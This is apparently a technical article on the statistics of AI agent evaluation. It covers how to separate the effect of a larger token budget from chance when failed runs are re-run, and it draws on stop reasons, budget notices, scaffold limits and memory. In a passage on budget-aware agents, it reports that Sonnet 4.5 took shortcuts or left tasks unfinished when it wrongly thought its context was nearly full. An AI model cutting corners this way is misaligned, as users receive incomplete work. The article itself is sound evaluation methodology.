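For a given task, let F1 and F2 be the values of F(t) at the old and new caps. Assume the two runs are independent and the cap doesn't alter what the agent does before reaching it. The first run fails with probability 1 − F1. The re-run then passes within the old cap with probability F1, passes beyond it with probability F2 − F1, and fails with probability 1 − F2.

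Averaging over all tasks in the benchmark, with E for the average as before, gives the expected share of tasks with each kind of new pass:

- within the old cap: E[(1 − F1)F1]
- beyond the old cap: E[(1 − F1)(F2 − F1)]
- all new passes: E[(1 − F1)F2]

What the evaluator wants to know is how much the larger budget raises pass@1, which is E[F2 − F1]. It lies between the last two quantities:

E[(1 − F1)(F2 − F1)] ≤ E[F2 − F1] ≤ E[(1 − F1)F2].

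The left-hand inequality holds because 1 − F1 is at most 1. Passes beyond the old cap undercount the budget's effect by E[F1(F2 − F1)]. This shortfall comes from tasks that the agent happened to pass the first time. The larger budget raises their success probability too, but the evaluator never re-runs them.

The right-hand inequality holds because (1 − F1)F2 equals F2 − F1F2. Since F2 is at most 1, F1F2 is at most F1, so F2 − F1F2 is at least F2 − F1. Counting all new passes overstates the effect by E[F1(1 − F2)], the share of tasks that pass the first run but would fail a fresh run at the new cap. This is a selection effect that comes from re-running only failures.

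The two bounds differ by E[(1 − F1)F1], the share of all tasks that failed at first and then passed within the old cap, which an evaluator can count from the sorted results. If nearly all the new passes are beyond the old cap, the bounds almost meet and the budget's effect is well determined. If half the new passes are within the old cap, the effect could be anything from half the new passes to all of them. In the 100-task example, with 11 passes within the old cap and 9 beyond it, the larger budget raises pass@1 by between 9 and 20 points. The 9 points from the same-budget control were the gain on the failed tasks alone.

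Now take a benchmark with two equally common types of task. The agent passes the first type half the time under the old cap and slightly more often under the new one (F1 = 0.5, F2 = 0.6). It can't do the second type at all under the old cap, but has a fair chance under the new one (F1 = 0, F2 = 0.4). With 100 tasks of each type, the average results are:

| F1 | F2 | Pass first run | Fail first run | Re-run passes within old cap | Re-run passes beyond old cap | Re-run fails | True gain |
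|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| **All 200 tasks** | | **50** | **150** | **25** | **45** | **80** | **50** |

The true gain is 50/200 = 0.25, which lies between the lower bound of 45/200 = 0.225 and the upper bound of 70/200 = 0.35. An evaluator who adds all the new passes to the first score reports a rise from 25% to 60%, but a single run of the whole benchmark at the new cap would average 50%.

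The table also explains both errors. The first run passed 50 tasks of the first type. If these were run again at the new cap, about 5 would pass only after exceeding the old cap, which is the difference between 45 and 50, and about 20 would fail, which is the difference between 70 and 50.

The bounds hold for averages, and the counts in one experiment will vary around those averages. In this benchmark, the number of passes beyond the old cap has a standard deviation of about 5. Its average is below the true gain of 50, but the number would exceed 50 in roughly 15% of experiments.

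### Re-running the passes as well

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which asks agents to break cryptographic schemes, shows how much the upper bound from re-running only failures can overstate a gain. Its researchers first gave Claude Mythos 5 two hours per task, and later repeated the entire benchmark with sixteen. On the schemes with no known practical attack, tested at full strength and in weakened versions, 57 tasks went from failure to success and 12 from success to failure, so total successes rose by 45, from 119 to 164. If they had re-run only the failures, the same 57 new successes would have raised the total to 176.

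The paper attributes the 12 losses to "single-sample noise". Re-running only the failures would have missed these losses, which offset about a fifth of the new passes. The two-hour result counted a task as passed if either of two runs succeeded. If the sixteen-hour result comes from one run per task, the comparison favors the shorter budget, and the effect of the extra time on pass@1 is larger than 45 tasks.

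Re-running every task takes more compute than re-running only the failures, and for a strong agent most of the re-runs go to tasks it already passed. An evaluator who has re-run only failures can still use the bounds, including for a time horizon, because the inequalities hold for any group of tasks, such as tasks of similar length. The evaluator can fit the curve twice, first adding to the original results only the new passes that used more tokens than the old cap, then adding all the new passes. Apart from sampling error, the first fit gives a low estimate of the horizon at the new cap and the second gives a high one.

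Suppose a benchmark contains 60 tasks that each take a person 6 hours. The agent passes 20 at the old cap. The re-run adds 6 passes within the old cap and 10 beyond it, so the success rate at the new cap is between 30/60 and 36/60. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier illustration, the horizon rises from 3 hours to between 6 and 9 hours. Reporting only the 9-hour figure would attribute three hours of the increase to the larger budget when they may have come from second tries.

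### Why the sorting describes runs rather than tasks

In the example with two types of task, 5 of the 45 passes beyond the old cap (11%) come from tasks that the agent could already pass half the time under that cap. Token counts can't distinguish those 5 from the other 40. The proportion depends on the mix of tasks, and would rise to 53% if nine in ten tasks were of this type.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake, which is to see a pass that falls within the old budget and conclude that the budget doesn't matter for that task. Such a pass proves only that F1 is above zero. If a task has F1 = 0.1 and F2 = 0.9, the larger budget makes success nine times as likely, but one in nine of the passes at the new cap will still fall within the old one.

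*CryptanalysisBench* includes a case where the time one run took is a poor guide to the time the task needs. With the sixteen-hour budget, Mythos 5 broke the encryption scheme RLCE-KEM after 3.2 hours, and the paper lists this among the attacks that were out of reach within two hours. But Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model on the benchmark overall, had broken the same scheme in about 100 minutes by reconstructing a published attack, so two hours can be enough for the task. Mythos 5's single success at 3.2 hours doesn't show whether it would ever finish within two, which depends on its own F1.

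Several failures at the old cap don't show that F1 is zero either. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent then passed 7 of those 83 tasks at least once. The paper doesn't count the 7 as tasks that the modifications made solvable, because an agent with a 0.1 chance of passing a task fails all eight runs 43% of the time. The same caution applies when the modification is a larger token budget.

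Classifying a task instead of a run requires estimating F1 and F2 for that task, which takes repeated runs. Bulut set aside problems that a given model could solve almost at once, then called a remaining problem budget-limited for that model if at least three of four fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens solved it. With so few attempts, a problem with a true success probability of 0.5 meets this threshold 31% of the time. Bulut also took 148 points in the models' reasoning from which one to three of four attempts had succeeded, and ran four more attempts from each. At 55 of these points, three to five of the eight attempts succeeded, so many of the outcomes were uncertain and not just poorly measured.

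The classification also depends on the model. As the budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Ministral-3's solve rate from scratch on the harder problems rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's stayed between 10% and 12%. Even with some of the categories merged, only 42 of 89 problems fell into the same category for both models.

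## Finding out why the first run stopped

The evaluator can also check the log of the first run to see how it ended. If the agent submitted a wrong answer after using 600,000 of its 2 million tokens, a larger budget wouldn't have helped. If it was still working when the scaffold stopped it at 2 million, it might have succeeded with more.

### Combining the stop reason with the token count

The table below covers tasks that failed on the first run and passed on the re-run. A first run "ended by itself" if the agent submitted a wrong answer, gave up or refused.

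| | Re-run passed within the old cap | Re-run passed beyond the old cap |
|---|---|---|
| **First run ended by itself** | Clearest sign of chance variation | Chance and budget probably both mattered |
| **First run hit the cap** | The agent can finish within the old cap, but may often run over it | Strongest sign of a budget limit, though not proof |

If the first run ended on its own and the re-run passed within the old cap, neither run used the extra budget. The larger cap therefore can't explain the new pass unless it changed how the agent worked.

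When a task is budget-limited, the first run typically stops at the token cap, and a second run with a higher cap passes after using more tokens than the old cap allowed. A task that the agent can sometimes finish within the old cap can produce the same result. If an agent needs anywhere from 1 to 4 million tokens for a task, and half its runs exceed an old cap of 2 million, two runs in a row will exceed that cap a quarter of the time.

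If the first run hits its token cap and a second run, under a larger cap, passes without exceeding the old one, the difference may not be pure chance. The first run was unfinished and might also have passed with more tokens. A larger budget may therefore raise the success rate on this task, even though the task can be solved within the old cap.

When the first run stopped on its own and the re-run went past the old cap, the larger budget couldn't have helped the first run, but the re-run needed it. The agent may have given up early the first time and persisted the second, and only more runs can show which behaviour is typical.

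An example shows how much the stop reason adds. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks of each of these kinds:

- **No budget effect:** the agent passes 50% of its runs under either cap. Under the old cap, it ends 40% by itself and hits the cap in 10%.
- **Token use varies around the cap:** the agent passes 40% of its runs under the old cap and 80% under the new one. Under the old cap, it ends 10% by itself and hits the cap in 50%.
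- **Budget-limited:** the agent passes no runs under the old cap and 60% under the new one. Under the old cap, it ends 10% by itself and hits the cap in 90%.

If the evaluator re-runs the failures once at the new cap, the average numbers of new passes are:

| Kind of task | Ended by itself, then passed within old cap | Hit cap, then passed within old cap | Ended by itself, then passed beyond old cap | Hit cap, then passed beyond old cap |
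|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget effect | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Varies around the cap | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Budget-limited | 0 | 0 | 6 | 54 |
| **All 300 tasks** | **24** | **25** | **10** | **74** |

The stop reason matters more for passes within the old cap than for passes beyond it. Within the old cap, 20 of the 24 passes (83%) come from tasks where the budget has no effect if the first run ended by itself, compared with 5 of 25 (20%) if it hit the cap. Beyond the old cap, budget-limited tasks account for 54 of 74 passes (73%) if the first run hit the cap and 6 of 10 (60%) if it ended by itself. These proportions depend on the mix of tasks, which an evaluator doesn't know in advance.

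The log must also record which limit stopped the run. If the scaffold stopped the first run at a time or message limit, and the re-run raises only the token cap, the first run belongs in neither row of the stop-reason table.

### Two models that fail in different ways

Two agents can fail equally often but reach the token limit at very different rates. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that several governments' AI safety institutes ran together. The cybersecurity part tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier Intercode tasks. Each model had ten runs per task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

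Models E and F both failed about nine in ten of their Cybench runs. Model E, the anonymous model mentioned earlier, hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures, compared with only 19% for Model F. Model F often used a tool that let it give up, and it abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%.

The share of runs that hit the cap limits how much a larger budget can raise the success rate. If the cap doesn't affect how an agent works, a run that ended by itself would have ended the same way under any larger cap. About 17% of all Model F's Cybench runs failed at the limit (0.19 × 0.9), so a larger budget could raise its success rate by at most about 17 percentage points. For Model E, the maximum gain is about 73 points.

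When the institutes ran Model E with a limit of 5 million tokens, its Cybench success rate barely changed. Seah and colleagues conclude that the token limit didn't cause its failures, but add that more capable models may respond differently.

They also used their existing runs to simulate limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens, much as Kassianik and colleagues did with lower spending limits. Neither method can simulate a limit above a run's actual cap, because the log ends there.

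If the simulation counts a run stopped at 2.5 million tokens as a failure at 3 million, the curve flattens at 2.5 million whether or not more tokens would have helped. The institutes had no Cybench runs of Model F with the 5-million-token limit, so we can't tell from its results whether it would have done better with more than 2.5 million.

Pooling runs with different token limits causes a similar problem, and the simulation combined runs from both limits. Suppose there are 400 runs at each limit, 40 in each set pass within 2.5 million tokens, and another 40 in the 5-million set pass later. The true success rate rises from 10% to 20%, but the pooled rate rises only to 15% because half the runs stopped by 2.5 million. To estimate the success rate at 5 million, an evaluator should use only the runs with that limit, or a method that treats runs cut off at 2.5 million as unfinished. The conclusion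 about Model E is better supported because it also rests on the actual runs at 5 million.

### Repeating runs without the forced stop

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) re-ran only the attempts that had exhausted their budget. They asked agents to label millions of product listings, search results or documents with a budget of 5 million tokens. This was far too few for the model to read every item, so the agent had to build a method that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model. Ten models each made two runs on each of three tasks, 60 runs in total.

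The scaffold stopped 21 runs when they reached the budget, and eight of these hadn't delivered the required file of answers. The agents ended the other 39 runs themselves. A larger budget would not have helped one run by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which ended with nearly 4.95 million tokens left because the agent had read a shortened view of the file and concluded that it contained only 49 items.

The researchers then reran the 21 budget-stopped runs from the beginning. They still told the agents about the 5-million budget but no longer stopped them when they exceeded it. In the original experiment, 48 of the 60 runs scored below the range the same model achieved when it answered a sample of items one at a time. With the new runs in place of the old ones, 47 did.

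A few averages rose sharply. On a task on detecting AI-written text, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect answer scores 1, Opus 5's average went from 0.713 to 0.929 and GPT 5.6 Sol's from 0.500 to 0.800. Sonthalia and colleagues attribute some of the weak original results to poor budget tracking. In one run on another task, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote that it should watch the budget, then launched a script that made thousands of model calls and soon used it up.

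The design doesn't rule out chance, because the paper describes no control that restarts the same 21 runs with the forced stop still in place. The eight runs without an answer file scored no better than uninformative guesses, so almost any re-run that produced a file would have scored higher.

In the paper, one Opus 5 run on the text-detection task scored 0.925. If this was one of the two original runs, as the context suggests, the other must have scored about 0.50, the score for delivering nothing, because the two averaged 0.713. In that case, Opus 5 could already reach about 0.93 with the forced stop in place, and a second try under the original rules might have produced the same improvement.

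The evidence for a budget effect is stronger for GPT 5.6 Sol, whose two original runs averaged no better than guessing, but an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will still fail twice in a row 49% of the time. Knowing how many tokens each new run used would help distinguish a budget effect from chance, since a run that finished within 5 million tokens didn't need the forced stop removed.

### Runs that hit the cap while going in circles

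An agent can use up its budget without getting any closer to a solution. In the joint exercise, Model E called the same tool with identical input at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 12.4% for Model F. The agent's reasoning at one step largely repeated the wording of the previous step in 55.3% of Model E's runs and 3.6% of Model F's. In one transcript, an agent stuck in a loop announced at turn 71 that it was giving up, then announced it again at turn 72. An evaluator who saw only that such a run had hit its cap could easily think the agent needed more time.

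Agents behave the same way on larger software projects. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 combinations of model and scaffold five runs each on 20 projects, such as writing a C compiler, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. One run made 877 identical tool calls in a row. In the Claude Code scaffold, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest streak of identical calls grew.

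The researchers also used a language model to sort 526 failures by cause. It classed 165 (31.4%) as timeouts and only 40 (7.6%) as cases where the agent stopped too early. The timeouts include agents caught in loops and programs that hung, as well as agents still making progress, so counting them can't show how many runs needed more time.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports one set-up in which 10 of 11 failures ended at the cap. It also warns that the cause may be the budget, the way the model works with its tools, or both.

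An agent may go in circles because its context has become too long for the model to handle well, or a run may be long because the agent was already going in circles. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found repeated, confused editing in 10.5% of the shortest quarter of failed coding runs and 52.9% of the longest quarter. The paper considers the second explanation more likely, but notes that the data can't settle which causes which. It also found that in about a tenth of the failures, in short and long runs alike, the agent had written a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it. More tokens would give those agents more opportunity to do damage.

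### Do longer runs succeed less often?

Several studies have found that failed runs are longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports this for every coding agent it examined and suggests that stopping some runs early could save computing power. In the joint exercise, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. Bai and colleagues found that agents had lower success rates on the software-repair tasks that used the most tokens.

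Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so long runs would succeed less often even if extra tokens never did any harm. These figures therefore may not mean that an agent still working after 2 million tokens is unlikely to succeed.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this with 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Across all tasks, every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. On the 416 tasks that some agents passed and others failed, however, the successful agents took more steps than the failed agents on the same task, averaging 44.0 compared with 39.6, and their runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

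The reversal shows that task difficulty distorts the simple comparison, but it doesn't show that extra steps cause success. Each agent made only one run per task, so comparing runs within a task means comparing different agents. The better agents may have taken more steps, for example because they tested their work more. The study also counted steps rather than tokens, and the number of tokens per step can vary widely.

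Bai and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by ranking each agent's four runs at the same task by the number of tokens used. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then levelled off. The runs that used the most tokens also viewed and edited the same files more often.

Desai and colleagues also ranked runs within each task, but pooled runs from different agents. The pass rate was 11.3% for the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens and 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. With about 260 runs in each group, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time, even if all runs were independent. The two groups may also differ in their mix of agents, since the scaffold strongly affects token use. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another.

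The pattern also varied by project. In a project to rewrite a robotics model, passing runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failing runs used 9.0 million. In another, to match protein networks, the medians were 18.5 million for passing runs and 19.5 million for failing runs.

Even a perfect comparison of long and short runs within one task wouldn't show whether a larger budget is useful. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at one task with a cap of 10 million tokens. Fifty end within 2 million, and 40 of these (80%) pass. The other 50 continue past 2 million, and only 15 of them (30%) pass. Although the long runs do much worse, a cap of 2 million would have turned those 15 passes into failures and lowered the overall success rate from 55% to 40%.

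The gain from a larger budget is the share of runs still going at the old cap multiplied by the share of those that would go on to pass. In this example, it is 50% × 30%, or 15 percentage points. For Model E on Cybench, a large share of runs reached the cap, but almost none of those passed between 2.5 and 5 million tokens. Counting the runs that hit the cap gives only the first share, and comparing long runs with short ones doesn't show what the capped runs would have done next.

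An evaluator who has saved the full state of a capped run can let it continue from where it stopped. If it then passes, that run needed more tokens than the cap allowed.

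## Checking whether the larger budget changed how the agent worked

Sorting new passes by tokens used and bounding the budget's effect both assume that the agent works the same way under either cap until it reaches the old one. If it doesn't, the larger budget can cause a re-run to pass within the old cap, and the evaluator will wrongly attribute that pass to chance.

Suppose an agent sees a limit of 2 million tokens, so it skips its tests to save tokens and submits a wrong patch after using 600,000. With a limit of 10 million, it runs the tests, finds the mistake and passes after using 1.5 million. The re-run passed because of the higher limit, even though it used fewer tokens than the original limit allowed.

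A same-budget control can test whether the larger budget changed how the agent worked. If it didn't, the control and the new-cap re-runs in the 100-task example should each produce about 11 passes within the old cap. Each count has a standard deviation of about 2, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 3, and only a gap of 6 or more would be hard to explain by chance.

The evaluator gets more data by comparing how all the re-runs develop, not just those that pass. If 40% of the control runs submit an answer or give up before 1 million tokens, but only 20% of the new-cap runs do, the larger cap has probably changed the agent's behaviour. This comparison can miss small changes, so the evaluator should also check for specific causes.

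### Agents that can see their budget

An agent can pace itself only if its context reveals the budget. Often it doesn't, because the scaffold counts the tokens and stops the run without warning. But according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 automatically receive the size of their context window (the most text they can take in at once) at the start of a conversation, and the space remaining after each tool call. Switching from a 200,000-token window to a 1-million-token window for the re-runs therefore changes what these models read, even if the prompt stays the same.

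Information about the remaining budget can affect how an agent works. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents shown how many tool calls remained chose different strategies under high and low budgets.

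Newer Claude models can also receive a running countdown of the budget left for a whole task. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model uses the countdown to pace itself and thinks less as the budget runs down. The budget is advisory, and developers set the hard limit separately.

The countdown also counts tokens differently from a typical cap. In Anthropic's example of an agent that makes three requests, the countdown falls by 19,000 tokens because each piece of text counts only once. Under Inspect's default rule, which counts the full input again at every request, the same work would use about 36,000 tokens. A countdown and a cap that both start at 2 million would therefore run out at different times.

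Agents don't always use budget information well. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier agents in *BAGEN* and found that they were consistently over-optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to complete. But training can improve budget awareness. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to adapt to a stated limit, so a later model may respond to its budget even if the current one ignores it.

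### A budget notice compared with a neutral sentence

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a coding agent about its budget cap changes its results. The agent, built on the open model qwen3-coder-30B, repaired short Python functions. After each attempt, it learned how many hidden tests the revised function passed.

The main experiment covered 136 tasks with four runs each, or 544 runs per condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some prompts stated the cap, while others contained a placebo, a neutral sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. The placebo helped separate the effect of the budget information from the effect of adding any sentence.

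| Sentence added to the prompt | Cap enforced? | Runs that passed | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget notice | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Neutral sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget notice | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap without adding a sentence lowered the pass rate by 20 points. With the cap in force, the pass rate was 2.8 points lower for the budget notice than for the neutral sentence (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). At a tighter cap, it was 4.2 points lower (interval −8.1 to −0.2). A countdown after each attempt also made little difference, with 58.0% of runs passing compared with 58.7% for a neutral line.

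The budget notice appeared to help by 4.4 points compared with no added sentence, but the neutral sentence helped by 7.2 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 10.5. Nabi and colleagues tested only one neutral sentence, so its mention of an evaluation may have had its own effect. Either way, a small change to the prompt between the first run and the re-run can produce new passes that aren't due to chance or extra tokens.

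The experiment is weaker evidence about budgets of millions of tokens, because an agent with room for two attempts has little opportunity to pace itself. It also compared having a notice with not having one, whereas an evaluator who raises the cap may be changing the number in an existing notice.

### Stating one budget and enforcing another

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* separates the budget stated in the agent's prompt from the budget the scaffold enforces. The agents had to build simulation models of power converters under a cap that counted only output tokens. On two tasks, one of eight runs passed with a cap of 115,000 tokens. The researchers then raised the enforced cap to 230,000 but left 115,000 in the prompt, and all four runs passed.

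The improvement is unlikely to be chance (P = 0.013), so a larger enforced cap can help even if the agent doesn't know about it. But four runs are too few to show that the figure stated in the prompt has no effect. An agent with a success probability of 0.47 would pass four times in a row about one time in twenty, so the true success rate could be much lower than 100%. Testing for an effect would take many more runs at 230,000 tokens, half with each figure in the prompt.

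The researchers also tried adding the number of tokens used and remaining to every tool result. With this notice, 12 of 16 runs passed, compared with 14 of 24 without it, a difference chance could easily produce. Only 2 of the 16 runs hit the cap, compared with 10 of the 24. That gap is larger, but one at least as large would appear about 8% of the time if the notice had no effect. If the notice does change how runs end, an evaluator shouldn't compare stop reasons between runs with it and runs without it.

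An evaluator whose prompt states the budget can use the same approach, re-running the failures under three conditions. In this hypothetical example there are 49 failures:

| Stated cap | Enforced cap | Passes within 2 million tokens | Passes beyond 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2 million | 11 | 0 |
| 2 million | 10 million | 11 | 6 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 16 | 9 |

An evaluator who had only the last row and sorted the passes by tokens would attribute 16 to chance and 9 to the budget. The first row shows that chance accounts for about 11, so the larger budget added about 14. Five of those 14 used no more tokens than the old cap allowed, and they passed because the agent worked differently when told it had more tokens. If real counts were this small, the evaluator would need several re-runs per task to be confident of a difference of five.

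The middle row keeps the prompt fixed, but it may understate what a larger budget can do. An agent told it has 2 million tokens may wrap up as it nears that figure, even though the scaffold would let it continue.

### Other limits in the scaffold

Evaluators who raise the token cap often raise other limits too. Suppose a first run stops at a limit of 50 turns (responses from the model) after using 500,000 tokens. The evaluator raises both the token cap and the turn limit, and the re-run passes on turn 80 after using 1.2 million tokens, which is still under the old token cap. Sorting by tokens would class this pass as possible under the old budget, but the old turn limit would have stopped the run at turn 50.

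Leaving the turn limit unchanged can cause the opposite problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, a limit of 50 turns corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 turns to about 16 million. With a 50-turn limit, raising the token cap from 2 million to 10 million would make almost no difference, and the evaluator might conclude that the agent can't use a larger budget.

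To avoid the first error, the evaluator should count a passing re-run as within the old budget only if it stayed within every limit that applied to the first run, including turns, time, tool calls and money. To avoid the second, the evaluator should check which limit stopped each failed re-run. Readers of published results often can't make either check. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit, 57 gave no turn limit and 47 gave no time limit.

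Context compaction can also differ between the two runs. The scaffold in that study replaces earlier turns with a summary once the context exceeds 130,000 tokens. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step, this would first happen after about 1.8 million total tokens. If the evaluator turned on compaction only for the re-runs, a pass at 1.4 million would be unaffected, but a pass at 1.9 million might depend on the summary. Logging the token count at each compaction lets the evaluator distinguish these cases. If the threshold depends on the cap or the context window size, changing either will also change the threshold.

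### Several graded answers in one run

Some scaffolds let an agent submit an answer, learn whether it is correct and try again within the same run. The evaluator reports the result as pass@1, but it is effectively pass@k because each graded answer is another try.

Suppose each answer takes 600,000 tokens and has a 20% chance of being correct, independently of the others. A cap of 2 million tokens allows three answers, and a cap of 10 million allows sixteen. The probability that at least one is correct rises from 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49 to 1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 0.97. Many of the extra passes come after 2 million tokens, so sorting passes by token count would attribute them to the larger budget, even though no single answer needed more than 600,000 tokens. Five separate runs at the 2-million-token cap would allow fifteen answers and raise the probability to 0.96. An agent allowed only one answer would score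 0.20 under either cap.

Answers within a real run aren't independent, because the agent can see its earlier attempts. It may learn from them or repeat the same mistake, so the formula is only a rough guide.

McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per run, which raised scores on all five benchmarks where they measured the effect. In one condition, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement, but it still benefited from the extra tries because the run counted as a success if any answer was correct. They excluded multiple-choice questions from one benchmark because an agent could have found the right option by guessing repeatedly.

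The agent in the budget-notice experiment also received a test result after every attempt, and a run passed if any graded attempt was correct. On a smaller set of 18 tasks, Nabi and colleagues found pass rates of 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4% with caps that allowed about one, two and four attempts. The larger caps gave the agent more graded attempts as well as more tokens, so we can't tell from the increase whether any single attempt needed a larger budget.

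Letting an agent submit several graded answers can still be a fair test if it would get the same feedback in real use. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or checking a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. An agent that writes and runs its own tests is different from one that submits several graded answers, because it gets no information from the grader.

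The evaluator should keep the number of answers allowed, the feedback and the scoring rule the same for both runs. If the re-runs allowed more answers, the evaluator can use a log of each answer and its token count to rescore them under the old limit. The rescored result is only approximate, because an agent that knows it can submit only one answer may check its work more carefully first.

### Memory and other machine resources

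Long runs sometimes need larger machines, and an evaluator who changes the machine along with the token cap may mistake the effect of extra memory for chance. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, keeping the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same. The strictest setting (1x) shut down a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit.

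| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | 5.8% to 2.1% | About 2 points, within noise |
| 3x to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | Almost 4 points |
| 1x to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | 6 points |

Far fewer runs crashed at 3x than at 1x, but the success rate didn't clearly improve (P = 0.40). Most of the runs that had crashed were on tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

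Above 3x, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash became a pass, more than 2 points of the increase would be unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. The full increase from 1x to no limit was statistically significant (P < 0.01).

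One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. An agent that always installs the packages would fail every run on a small machine but might pass on a larger one using few tokens. Sorting by tokens would misclassify this as chance variation, even though the agent could not have passed on the small machine.

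The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when its servers are busy. Slower responses could matter when runs have a time limit.

An evaluator can check the first runs for memory errors, stopped environments and tool calls that timed out. If the re-runs need a larger machine, the same-budget control should use it too. Alternating control runs with larger-budget re-runs spreads any slow periods across both.

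The rule for replacing faulty runs can itself introduce bias. In the power-electronics study, the researchers kept passes but re-ran failures when a disturbance, such as a slow shared queue, could only have made the task harder. Suppose an agent passes 40% of disturbed runs and 50% of normal ones. Once the failures are re-run, the disturbed runs end up with a pass rate of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, higher than the 50% for normal runs. Replacing every disturbed run, whether it passed or failed, avoids this bias.

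### What to hold fixed

Apart from the token cap, the first run, the re-run and any same-budget control should have the same:

- model version, settings, prompt, tools and scaffold version
- budget information, including notices, countdowns and the stated size of the context window
- token-counting rule, context window and compaction threshold
- limits on turns, time, tool calls and money, set high enough that the token cap is the one that matters
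- number of answers, feedback after each answer and scoring rule
- memory, processing power and number of tasks running at once
- rule for replacing faulty runs, applied to passes and failures alike

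## Estimating both effects with repeated runs

The methods above start from one run per task and re-run only the failures, so they can only bound the budget's effect. An evaluator who can run every task several times can estimate that effect directly, along with the effect of trying again.

### The design

1. Run every task several times at the new cap, including the tasks that passed the first time. Use the same number of runs for each task, and fix that number in advance.
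2. Start each run from the beginning, with no information about the others.
3. For each run that succeeds, record how many tokens it had used at its first success. For each run that doesn't, record how many tokens it used and why it ended.

These runs also give the success rate at any smaller token cap, as with the success-by-tokens curves described earlier. To find the rate at 2 million tokens, for example, the evaluator counts only the successes that came within that limit.

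*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) uses this method to estimate results at smaller budgets from recorded answers to maths questions. The method again assumes that the cap doesn't affect how the agent works before reaching it. The evaluator can check this against the original run, which covered every task once at the old cap. If that run scored 37% and the new runs score 50% when scored at that cap, the larger budget may have changed how the agent works.

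### The averaged success-by-tokens curve

Suppose there are N tasks with n runs each. Let κ(i, j) be the number of tokens that run j of task i had used when it first succeeded, or infinity if it never did. The estimated success-by-tokens curve, averaged over tasks, is

F̂(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[κ(i, j) ≤ t],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the run succeeded within t tokens and 0 otherwise. In words, the evaluator finds the share of each task's runs that succeeded by t, then averages those shares. At any one cap, the result is the mean of the n single-run scores, which is the estimate of pass@1.

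McFadyen and colleagues compute their curves this way from five runs per task. For a benchmark with partial credit, they score a run as zero until it reaches its best score, and give it that score from then on. This understates results at small caps. For example, a run that scores 0.5 after 1 million tokens and 0.6 after 3 million counts as zero at 2 million. Recording the best score so far at each token count would avoid the problem.

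### A worked example

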